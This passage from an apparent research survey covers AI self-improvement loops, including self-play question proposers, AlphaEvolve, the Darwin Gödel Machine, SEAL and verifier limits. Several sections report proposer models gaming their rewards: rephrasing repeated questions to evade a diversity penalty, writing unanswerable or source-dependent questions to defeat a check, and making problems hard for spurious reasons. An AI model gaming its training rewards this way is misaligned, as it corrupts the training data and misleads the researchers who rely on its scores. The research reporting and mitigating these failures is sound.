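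Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* how much a proposer draws on its earlier training. They had several models write 1,000 queries each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. The sets differed markedly between models. DeepSeek-V4's contained about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5's about 11, compared with 20 in a pool of 175 existing instructions. When the proposer could use that whole pool for examples, its queries covered about 29 kinds, more than twice as many as without examples.

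Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained both a generator and a learner without any natural data, which is much closer to AlphaZero's starting point than either Absolute Zero or R-Zero. The generator searches for programs whose output is useful to learn from. These programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any computation. Although the learner never trained on natural data, its ability to predict such data improved predictably as the team used more computation. The team presents this as an initial proof of concept, and it tests prediction rather than the ability to solve mathematics problems.

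### How proposers go wrong

R-Zero penalizes repetition only within a batch and compares only the wording of questions. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), the proposer can avoid the penalty by reusing kinds of question from earlier rounds or by testing the same skill in new words. Either way, the training data look more varied than they are. The penalty still helps, since removing it lowered R-Zero's mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76.

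A proposer can also learn to make problems that are hard for the wrong reason. Bailey and colleagues attribute the plateaus in long self-play runs to this. In the clearest example, their theorem-proving loop produced conjectures that joined many claims with "or".

Even an honest proposer has a moving target. *DARC* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ with probability

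1 / (1 + e^−(φ−τ)).

A proposer that targets a 50% success rate does best with a question for which τ equals φ. If the solver's ability then rises by 1, it answers that question correctly 73% of the time, and R-Zero's reward for the question falls from 1 to 0.54. Each solver update therefore changes which questions the proposer should write, and training on the new questions changes the solver again. *DARC* argues that this coupling makes training inherently unstable and proposes training the two roles separately.

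### Measuring what is left to learn

Several 2026 studies look for a common cause behind these failures. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that the proposer, solver and verifier must work together to keep increasing the amount of learnable information, and that competition between the proposer and solver alone won't ensure this.

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem on closed loops appeared in the first section, turned the idea into a measurement. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts each text x, using

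ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) Σ log M(x_k | x_<k),

where M is the small model, |x| is the number of tokens and the sum runs over them. The learnable information gain of round t is the average of ℓ over the new round's data minus its average over the previous round's. If the new data are as easy to predict as the old, the gain is zero and the round has probably added nothing.

If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals

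C_t = KL(D_t ‖ D_{t−1}) + H(D_t) − H(D_{t−1}),

where D_t is the distribution of the new data, KL measures how far it is from the old distribution, and H is entropy, which measures variety. The formula also exposes a weakness. Data that have changed but become less varied can score zero, because the two effects cancel. Unfamiliar nonsense, on the other hand, would score highly. The measure detects new patterns in the text, and someone still has to establish that they are worth learning.

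The gain worked well as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

| Round | Accuracy, one attempt | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
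| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, the model had lost many of its ways of solving problems and, unlike the models Yue and colleagues studied, had not become more reliable.

In six loops, including Absolute Zero, accuracy rose, plateaued and then declined over 15 rounds. A sound verifier therefore didn't prevent the decline, at least when the model practised on code and was tested on mathematics. In every loop, the gain fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once the gain had stayed below that threshold for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the average for the best checkpoints.

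Stopping early preserves the gains but adds no more. For further gains, Wang and colleagues used outside problems that were new to the model and similar to the ones it got wrong. This raised their best system's average mathematics score by 2.1 points.

### SPICE: problems drawn from documents

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues at Meta published in October 2025, bases every question on a passage from an outside corpus of 20,000 documents, some on mathematics and others on general subjects. The proposer reads the passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver, which is the same model, has to answer without seeing the passage.

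SPICE gives the proposer a passage that the solver doesn't see, whereas both roles in R-Zero have the same information. The SPICE proposer can therefore set a hard question and still have a reliable answer. That reliability depends on the proposer reading the passage correctly, because no program checks that the question matches it.

Liu and colleagues use a passage about the sizes of the Sun and Moon to show how the questions developed. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it described an alien moon that causes perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to the star, which requires several steps of proportional reasoning. An early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when it was given the final proposer's questions. The final solver correctly answered 85% of an early proposer's questions, up from 55%.

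| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

Running SPICE without its documents directly tests their contribution. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.9 with the corpus and 40.7 without it. Even without the corpus, the loop gained nearly five points over the base model, so the documents account for about two fifths of the total improvement.

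What the model learned also depended on the documents it read. It averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general ones. Better practice alone would not produce that pattern, so at least part of the gain came from the documents' content.

### Search Self-play: problems built with a search tool

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, runs several searches to find facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then searches for the answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often.

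The proposer can exploit that reward by writing questions with no correct answer, since no solver can get them right. Before accepting a question, the loop therefore gives the solver all the documents the proposer found and asks it to answer without searching. If the solver fails, the loop discards the question.

The proposer could still exploit the check. If its search returned five biographies, it could generate the question "Who was born first?", which is easy to answer from those five documents and impossible to answer without them. Lu and colleagues made this exploit harder by mixing in documents from other searches.

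| Check on the proposer's questions | Simpler questions | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| The proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With four unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With seven unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model from 22.3 to 48.7. Much of the gain probably came from learning to use the search tool and follow instructions, since the instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 41.5 and finished at 49.5. Agents that had already trained heavily on search gained only about two points. Lu and colleagues tested the loop with and without its check and its training, but always with the search tool, so their tests don't isolate the value of searching the way SPICE's test isolates the value of documents.

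Both the proposer and the solver had to learn. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions and began to do worse on outside tests. Its final average was 44.2, compared with 49.5 when both learned.

### Filtering problems and anchoring rewards

Search Self-play's check supports a broader finding from *Survive or Collapse* (2026), that stable self-play depends on a strict gate on which proposed problems enter the training data. With this gate, training stayed stable under every reward the researchers tried for scoring the model on the admitted problems, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the gate, no reward kept training stable.

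The study also found that when the solver scores itself by agreement, giving only the proposer access to the true answers can cause a faster collapse than giving them to neither. The researchers attribute this to the proposer writing clean problems, on which the solver quickly settles into answers that are consistent but wrong.

R-Zero has a gate, and removing it lowered scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning. But the gate measures how often the solver's answers agree with each other, so it can't detect a question on which the majority answer is wrong. Absolute Zero's gate runs the program instead, and Search Self-play's checks against documents. A training loop can also avoid collapse but fail to improve because the model has nothing new to learn. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* observes that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement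 where the evaluator is more reliable.

Bad training data is hardest to filter out when no program can check the answers. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found that most stay in checkable domains such as mathematics and code. They also tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while guessing would give 50%. With an explicit list of criteria, it rose to between 64% and 84%. Even then, a loop that relied on such a judge would train on many wrong verdicts.

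### Whether a loop with a corpus is closed

SPICE's loop is closed only in the sense that nobody writes questions or marks answers. It still takes in outside information, and Liu and colleagues contrast it with closed-loop self-play, which they expect to stagnate. Search Self-play is even more open, because its answers come from public training sets that people assembled and its search tool covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

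The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero is also an outside source, and it can keep giving correct outputs for programs that nobody has written before. A corpus contains only what people have already put into it. Loops like SPICE can get more training value from existing text, much of which isn't in the form of problems and answers, but they have no source text for a subject that nobody has written about.

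### The longest runs

Bailey and colleagues did the longest self-play run among the 2026 studies, with 200 rounds of theorem proving. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the level where they expected their best ordinary reinforcement learning to stop improving. It too was slowing towards a limit, even though it had a proof checker, a guide and a fixed set of target problems, all of which R-Zero lacks.

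Rounds differ so much in size that round counts are a poor way to compare loops. SPICE improved steadily over 640 training steps. At R-Zero's 15 solver steps per round, that equals about 43 rounds, nearly three times the length of the 15-round runs in which all six loops declined. Yu and colleagues again found early improvement that soon stopped, this time in two mathematics models trained on labels they generated themselves. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, after which further rounds helped little or made it worse.

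## AlphaEvolve and other loops applied to AI research

The loops described so far trained models on games, mathematics, programming and search questions. To speed up AI research, a loop would have to improve the work of developing AI, which consists of writing software, choosing experiments and designing training runs. AI already writes much of the software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites an Anthropic report that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing research directions remained the bottleneck. The best-documented case of AI-written code feeding back into a model's own training is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

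### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves a program by editing and testing it thousands of times. A person supplies a working first version, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

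1. Sample. It draws a parent program from a database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Propose. Gemini sees these programs with their scores and writes an edit to the parent. A small, fast version of Gemini supplies most of the ideas and a larger one supplies occasional better ones.
3. Test. The evaluation function scores the edited program, starting with cheap tests so that bad edits drop out early.
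4. Store. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a varied stock of programs as well as the best ones.

AlphaEvolve uses its evaluation function as the verifier and repeated editing as the amplifier. In one case, it made 15 successive changes to a standard search program. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. The results were clearly worse when Gemini edited the same starting program every time, so that no edit could build on another.

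AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer model outputs than FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind. FunSearch used millions and needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so its developers can spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single program.

### What it gained for Gemini

Training Gemini involves a huge number of matrix multiplications, performed by small, specialised programs called kernels. A kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the chip. Engineers used to spend months working out rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's measured running time on real chips. The team collected matrix shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the rest to test whether the rule worked on shapes it hadn't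 been given.

The search took days, and the new rule it found made the kernel run 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. It also cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The 23% speedup cut training time by only 1% because this kernel takes up little of that time. If the speedup applied evenly, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that. Further gains have to come from other parts of the system, and AlphaEvolve found some. It sped up a kernel for attention, a widely used model component, by 32%, though that kernel was for running a model rather than training it. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

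None of this changed what Gemini learned. The tiling rule speeds up multiplications without changing their results, so the next Gemini model trains on the same data in slightly less time.

### A feedback loop of months

Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this feedback moderate and say that the loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take "on the order of months". If every round took three months and cut training time by another 1%, training would take about a third less time after ten years and 40 rounds. Gains that small and slow would hardly affect the pace of AI progress, but larger ones could. AlphaEvolve gets better results with a better language model, so it also benefits from progress made elsewhere.

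AlphaEvolve gets much better results from Gemini than Gemini would produce in a single attempt, but it does not distill those results into Gemini's weights, so the next problem starts with the same model. Novikov and colleagues call training the next generation of base models on AlphaEvolve's results a natural next step and expect that it would probably improve AlphaEvolve as well. AlphaEvolve's database already contains thousands of scored programs, which are much of what this training would need. Training a successor model this way would complete the cycle of amplification and distillation that AlphaGo Zero ran.

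### AlphaEvolve's second year

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. AlphaEvolve had also contributed to the design of Google's next AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In July, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the system's general release.

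Klarna's result is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily, while an ordinary company's code has more inefficiency left to remove. If so, a gain as large as Klarna's would be hard to repeat on the same model.

People still have to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions. They discovered many of those constraints only after seeing the first results. In the original AlphaEvolve project, outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems and advised on how to pose them.

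### What changes in each system

Systems that improve AI differ in what they change. Some rewrite the code around a language model without changing the model, others change the model's own training data and weights, and a third group changes how another model trains. A successor can benefit from all three, but only the last two are directly relevant to whether AI can supply the successor's training data. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a marginal example of the third group because it changed only the speed of training.

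### The Darwin Gödel Machine: better code around a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) belongs to the first group. It is a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code) that edits its own program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

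The system starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

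Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gained the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. They ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, and its weights never changed.

The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only the latest version improved less. A system in which the original agent made all the modifications also improved less, and its gains tapered off quickly. This is evidence that the agents became better at improving agents, as well as at the tasks.

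Choosing the best of 80 agents by score slightly overstates that agent's ability, so results on models and tests not used in the search are more informative.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

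Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages. The improvements carried over well in three of the four cases. The second row is the most relevant to successors, because a newer model gained more from the code than did the model that had written it. However, these gains came from better software, and no model trained on anything the agents produced.

The run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and they expect the fixed model to limit what the system can do. They suggest letting the system rewrite its own training script, which would move it into the second group. The agents also couldn't change the human-designed procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

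Later systems relax some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score alone (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). HyperAgents also makes the modification procedure editable (*Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, 2026). All of these systems still need some source of scores. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that even the DGM relies on outside benchmarks that people built.

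### SEAL: training data judged by what a model learns from it

SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes the model itself. It trains a model to write its own training data and rewards the model according to how much training on that data improves its performance.

In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. For each of 50 passages, the team tried five lists and kept the one that produced the best answers. The original model then trained to write lists like the ones kept. This is the ReST-EM method from the section on STaR and ReST, with a small training run as the verifier. Because the loop measures how each list affects the answers, nobody has to specify what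 good training data looks like.

The team ran two rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested it both when it learned from a single passage at a time and when it trained on 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
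| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could later recall, while training on restatements of its content helped a lot. With one passage, SEAL's data matched data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, and training the model to write better data added 7.3 points over the untrained model's lists of implications. With 200 passages, that training added only 2.8 points, so most of the gain came from writing implications at all.

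In a second experiment, a small Llama model picked from a menu of data transformations and training settings to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had learned to choose. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the team had selected ones that a good human-designed setup could solve, so human choices would have scored 100%.

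SEAL's gains shrank after the second round, apparently because the model had settled into a style that breaks a passage into simple facts, and refining it further could add little. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each update for such forgetting before accepting it.

SEAL comes closest of the systems in this section to testing whether a model can write teaching material for another model. Davidson's forecast depends on AI doing this for research techniques that no human has written about, and Zweiger and colleagues propose a version that would write new pre-training text for future models. Their experiments are a long way from that, because the facts came from existing passages and the reward required questions and answers that people had written for each passage. The team suggests that the model could write its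 own questions while the passage is in view, as SPICE's proposer does.

### Letting the model choose its own recipe

Zweiger and colleagues told their model what kind of data to write, but in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own instructions for turning a passage into training data and picked settings such as the learning rate. This is closer to research because the model has to invent a method and find out whether it works.

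The best human-written instruction, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, reached 50.3% accuracy. The model's own instructions peaked at 45.1%, and only when it was given an archive of earlier attempts with their scores. That was still better than the human-written instruction from SEAL's main experiment, which was to generate implications of the passage.

Its instructions also quickly became similar. The archive gave some protection against this at first, but later seemed to speed it up. Cheong and colleagues think the loop would need an explicit reward for novelty. The conjecturers and proposers in earlier sections had the same weakness, but here it affects the method of making data as well as the data.

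They also point out that AlphaEvolve and the DGM keep the proposing model frozen, which could limit progress once the easy improvements are gone. ThetaEvolve, a system they cite, addresses this by training the proposing model with reinforcement learning during the search. However, people fixed that training method in advance, so the model learns to propose better programs but cannot change how it learns.

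### Training models on research tasks

To improve at research through practice, AI models need research problems, and the collections made by people are too small. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) therefore uses GPT-5 to write more. Each task consists of a machine-learning problem, a public dataset, starting code and a program that scores submissions. GPT-5 then attempts the tasks, a filter selects the good attempts, and a smaller model learns to imitate them.

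This solves part of the supply problem, since there are many public datasets and GPT-5 can write any number of tasks. But like the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1's samples, the student learns from a stronger teacher, and the data contain only research that GPT-5 could already do. The tasks also need a score that a program can compute within one attempt. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to improve other language models, describes automated research as a long-horizon problem that combines reading, experimenting and repeated revision, and a short task with a single score covers only some of that.

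Another approach is to learn which experiments are worth running. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four American universities, tested whether language models can predict the results of AI experiments. The team collected more than 2,600 records of real experiments from nine research environments, covering pre-training, later training and running finished models. The experiments had used over 171,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

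Knowledge drawn from past experiments helped models rank new experiments in the same environment. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also tested the predictions in a research loop that could run only a fixed number of experiments. Knowledge from the same environment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

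The second figure is the best evidence here that research skill carries over to unfamiliar problems. About three quarters of the benefit remained when the knowledge came from other problems. However, the problems were fairly similar, since all of them concerned building or running AI models, and a higher best result in a short search does not show better research in general. Even so, adding research knowledge from past experiments could often improve the rankings more than switching to a different language model or letting it reason for longer.

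This is encouraging for the idea that experiments can serve as training data. AI research systems usually waste the experience they gain from experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one project to the next but no knowledge of method builds up. Records of what worked and what failed are one way to store that knowledge. A model could also be trained directly on these records to become a better predictor and then choose better experiments, but the Amazon team leaves that step for later.

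### What a trial costs

All of these loops learn from trials, and trials in AI research can be slow. AlphaGo Zero chose a move in 0.4 seconds, but only a finished game has a result, and a game took about 84 seconds on four chips. SEAL needed 30 to 45 seconds to test one list of implications, because each test involved training a model. The system in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* took 40 to 60 minutes per iteration, and the DGM produced a new agent about every four hours.

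Suppose a model had to learn from a million experiments, fewer than the roughly five million trials that AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and R1-Zero each used. If each experiment uses 8 chips and a laboratory sets aside 10,000 chips, it can run 1,250 experiments at a time, so a million experiments take 800 batches. That would take 33 days if each experiment lasts an hour, or about 15 years if each lasts a week.

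| One trial | Chip-hours per trial | A million trials on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A game of AlphaGo Zero self-play | 0.09 | 9 hours |
| An experiment of one hour on 8 chips | 8 | 33 days |
| The average experiment in the Amazon team's records | 66 | 9 months |
| An experiment of one week on 8 chips | 1,344 | 15 years |

These figures are illustrative. The chips in the first row are much older than those in the third, a large laboratory could use more than 10,000 chips, and nobody knows how many experiments a model would need. But the table shows that the answer depends mostly on how long a useful experiment takes.

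Smaller experiments would help most. Cutting an experiment from a week to an hour makes it 168 times faster, but this is useful only if the short version gives the same result. Sometimes it does, as with Jones's small Hex boards. But Wu's short tests probably understated several of KataGo's improvements, and a short run would have missed the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found. A model that practised only on short experiments could become good at finding improvements that fade at full scale, and miss those that take time to appear.

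Prediction could reduce the number of experiments by ruling out unpromising ideas. If a model could reliably discard nine ideas in ten, the 15 years would fall to about 18 months. The improvements in the Amazon team's study are much smaller than that. Predictions also cannot replace experiments as training data, because a model that learns from its own predictions has the same problem R-Zero had with its majority votes.

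Learning more from each trial (better sample efficiency) could make a similar difference. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions, and SEAL improved noticeably after testing about 500 lists. With 5,000 week-long experiments instead of a million, the same 10,000 chips would finish in four weeks. But AlphaEvolve uses those thousands of attempts on a single problem, and SEAL learned one style of note-taking, so learning to do research in general could take far more trials.

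Those four weeks would also contain only four batches, so the model could build on earlier results just three times. Novikov and colleagues mention that slow tests limit how many changes can follow one another. The matrix multiplication program took 15 successive edits. If testing each edit had taken a week, the edits would have taken at least 15 weeks, however many chips DeepMind had used.

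## What bounded the loops

Most of the game-playing loops kept improving until they reached perfect play or their developers ended the run. Several of the language-model loops slowed or stopped within a few rounds. In the last column of the table, "restart" means that researchers retrained the starting model on the data. That is a weaker test than training a successor with a different design.

| Case | Source of problems | Verifier | Amplification | Where gains stopped | Likeliest cause | Separate model trained on the data? |
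|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Iteration (Hex) | Self-play | Game rules | Tree search | Still rising | Run ended | Restart |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Game rules | Tree search | Still rising after 40 days | Run ended | Four networks, not compared with their source |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Game rules | Tree search | Slowed in chess | Draws, perhaps network size | No |
| Small Hex boards, Connect Four | Self-play | Game rules | Tree search | At or near perfect play | Highest possible score | No |
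| KataGo | Self-play, some chosen positions | Game rules | Tree search | Ratings still rising, but odd attacks succeed | Positions self-play rarely reaches | Yes, and it was stronger |
| STaR | Human datasets | Answer key | Sampling, hints | 10.7% on GSM8K | Weak starting model | Restart |
| ReST | Human sentences | Reward model | Sampling | Human ratings peaked after one Grow step | Verifier errors | No |
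| ReST-EM | Human datasets | Answer key, program tests | Sampling | Rounds 1 to 3 | Too few problems | Restart, and a smaller model |
| AlphaProof | Translated human problems | Lean | Tree search | Still rising | Run ended | No |
| STP | Human problems, own conjectures | Lean | Sampling | Slowing at 48 rounds | Unclear | Restart |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Human questions | Answer keys, program tests | Sampling, longer reasoning | No plateau reported | Unknown | Restart, and six smaller models |
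| Absolute Zero | Proposer | Python | Sampling | About 200 steps, smallest model only | Perhaps model size | No |
| R-Zero | Proposer | Majority vote | Voting | Rounds 1 to 4 | Wrong labels, lost variety | No |
| SPICE | Proposer with documents | Answer from the passage | Sampling | Still rising at 640 steps | Run ended | No |
| SEAL | Human-chosen passages | Test after training | Sampling | Round 2 | Settled into one style | Copies of the same model |
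| AlphaEvolve | People | Evaluation function | Repeated editing | 1% off Gemini's training time | Little left to save in that kernel | No model trained |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming benchmarks | Program tests | Repeated editing | 50% on SWE-bench | Run ended | No model trained |

Some of these causes are guesses, because few of the projects changed one thing at a time. Other experiments have isolated individual limits.

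### The gap between generating and verifying

Without an outside verifier, a model can improve only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation–verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them, they define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is the average score, û_g is the judge's rating of an answer, and w turns the rating into a weight. f[w(û_g)] is the original model with its answers reweighted by those weights. If w either keeps or discards each answer, the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

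Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is 17 points. Dividing the gap by the room for improvement, here 60 points, gives a relative gap of 0.29.

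Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models that judged their own answers. With some judging methods, the relative gap, which is the gap as a share of the room for improvement, rose steadily and roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had an absolute gap of 2.1 points and one with 72 billion had 2.5. The larger model made half as many errors, so its relative gap was about 10%, compared with 4% for the smaller one. Models given further training after pre-training did not reliably follow the pattern.

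These experiments also show that a weak starting model can fail to recognise its own good answers. The smallest Qwen model in that family got 11% of GSM8K questions right, so it had good answers to select, but six of the eight ways of filtering its answers lowered its accuracy. GPT-2 failed in STaR for a different reason. The answer key could be used to identify good answers, but GPT-2 produced too few of them. DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models also failed, though the models differed in more than size.

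A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a given model to check. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, filtering raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but did not help the 7-billion-parameter version. On trivia questions, even the largest models gained less than one point from filtering, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against.

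When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. This is the clearest case of a loop running out of amplification, because the team measured the benefit of filtering separately from the effect of training. They could therefore see that the smaller models improved more in the first round than filtering could explain, because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. Part of the large first-round gains in other loops may have the same cause.

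Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a simple equation. If G is the gap between a model's ability to solve and its ability to verify, then

dG/dt = −(α − β)E,

where α and β are the rates at which solving and verifying improve, and E is a driving force that grows with the gap. Solving improves faster than verifying, so the gap closes and the driving force weakens. If E is roughly linear in G, both abilities approach their limits exponentially, and a larger gap at the start leads to a better final solver. The curves fit several models well. However, the team measured ability by how confident a model was in its answers, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would also appear to improve.

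The gap doesn't have to close this quickly when the amplifier can use something outside the model. In the MuZero paper's Go experiment, longer searches stayed useful throughout training.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

By the data processing inequality, a closed loop can't add information, yet models do improve somewhat by judging themselves. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as sharpening, in which training makes it easier for the model to turn knowledge it already contains into answers.

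In the simplest version, the model's rating of a response y to a prompt x is the probability it already gives that response:

r(y|x) = log π(y|x).

A perfectly sharpened model would always give the response with the highest rating. Suppose that a model gives one answer with probability 30% and each of 70 other answers with probability 1%. After perfect sharpening, it would give the first answer every time. Accuracy on the question would rise from 30% to 100% if that answer is right, but fall from 1% to zero if one of the others is right instead.

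Sharpening takes computation because finding a model's most probable response can be extremely hard, even though checking the probability of a given response is easy. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable complete answer. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable. This often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. They also trained some of the models on the selected responses and found that this could give a model's direct answers much the same benefit.

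Their theory also predicts that training on selected samples should fail without coverage, which means that the base model gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. In theory, reinforcement learning can get around this condition by deliberately exploring responses that the base model rarely gives. This is compatible with both findings in the pass@k dispute, that most runs make existing abilities more reliable and that some find new combinations of steps.

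### A fixed set of problems

Bailey and colleagues trained a theorem prover with and without conjectures written by the model, and its estimated limit was higher with them. This is the best evidence that a fixed problem set limited the loops. ReST-EM also levelled off sooner in programming than in mathematics. It had fewer programming problems, but the two subjects and their verifiers differ in other ways too.

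A loop can make good use of a small set if it keeps finding different solutions. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write complete video games from one-paragraph briefs. A program kept each game that launched without errors, and the model then trained on those games along with 111 written by people. After three rounds, 42.2% of its attempts at unfamiliar types of game launched, up from 8.8%.

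In the first round, the model trained on 67 of its own games and reached 13.6%. When Zhou and colleagues instead added 67 exact copies of the human games, the rate fell to 5.6%. With only eight of the model's games, the rate still rose to 11.3%, so new working solutions mattered more than the amount of data. The loop was also running out of unsolved briefs. The model's successful games covered 48 of the 111 training briefs in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third. A fourth round could still have found new solutions to briefs it had already solved.

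### Wrong answers that pass the check

The effect of a verifier's mistakes depends on whether they repeat. In a simple example, a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in five. Each round of training moves the model halfway towards the mix of answers that passed.

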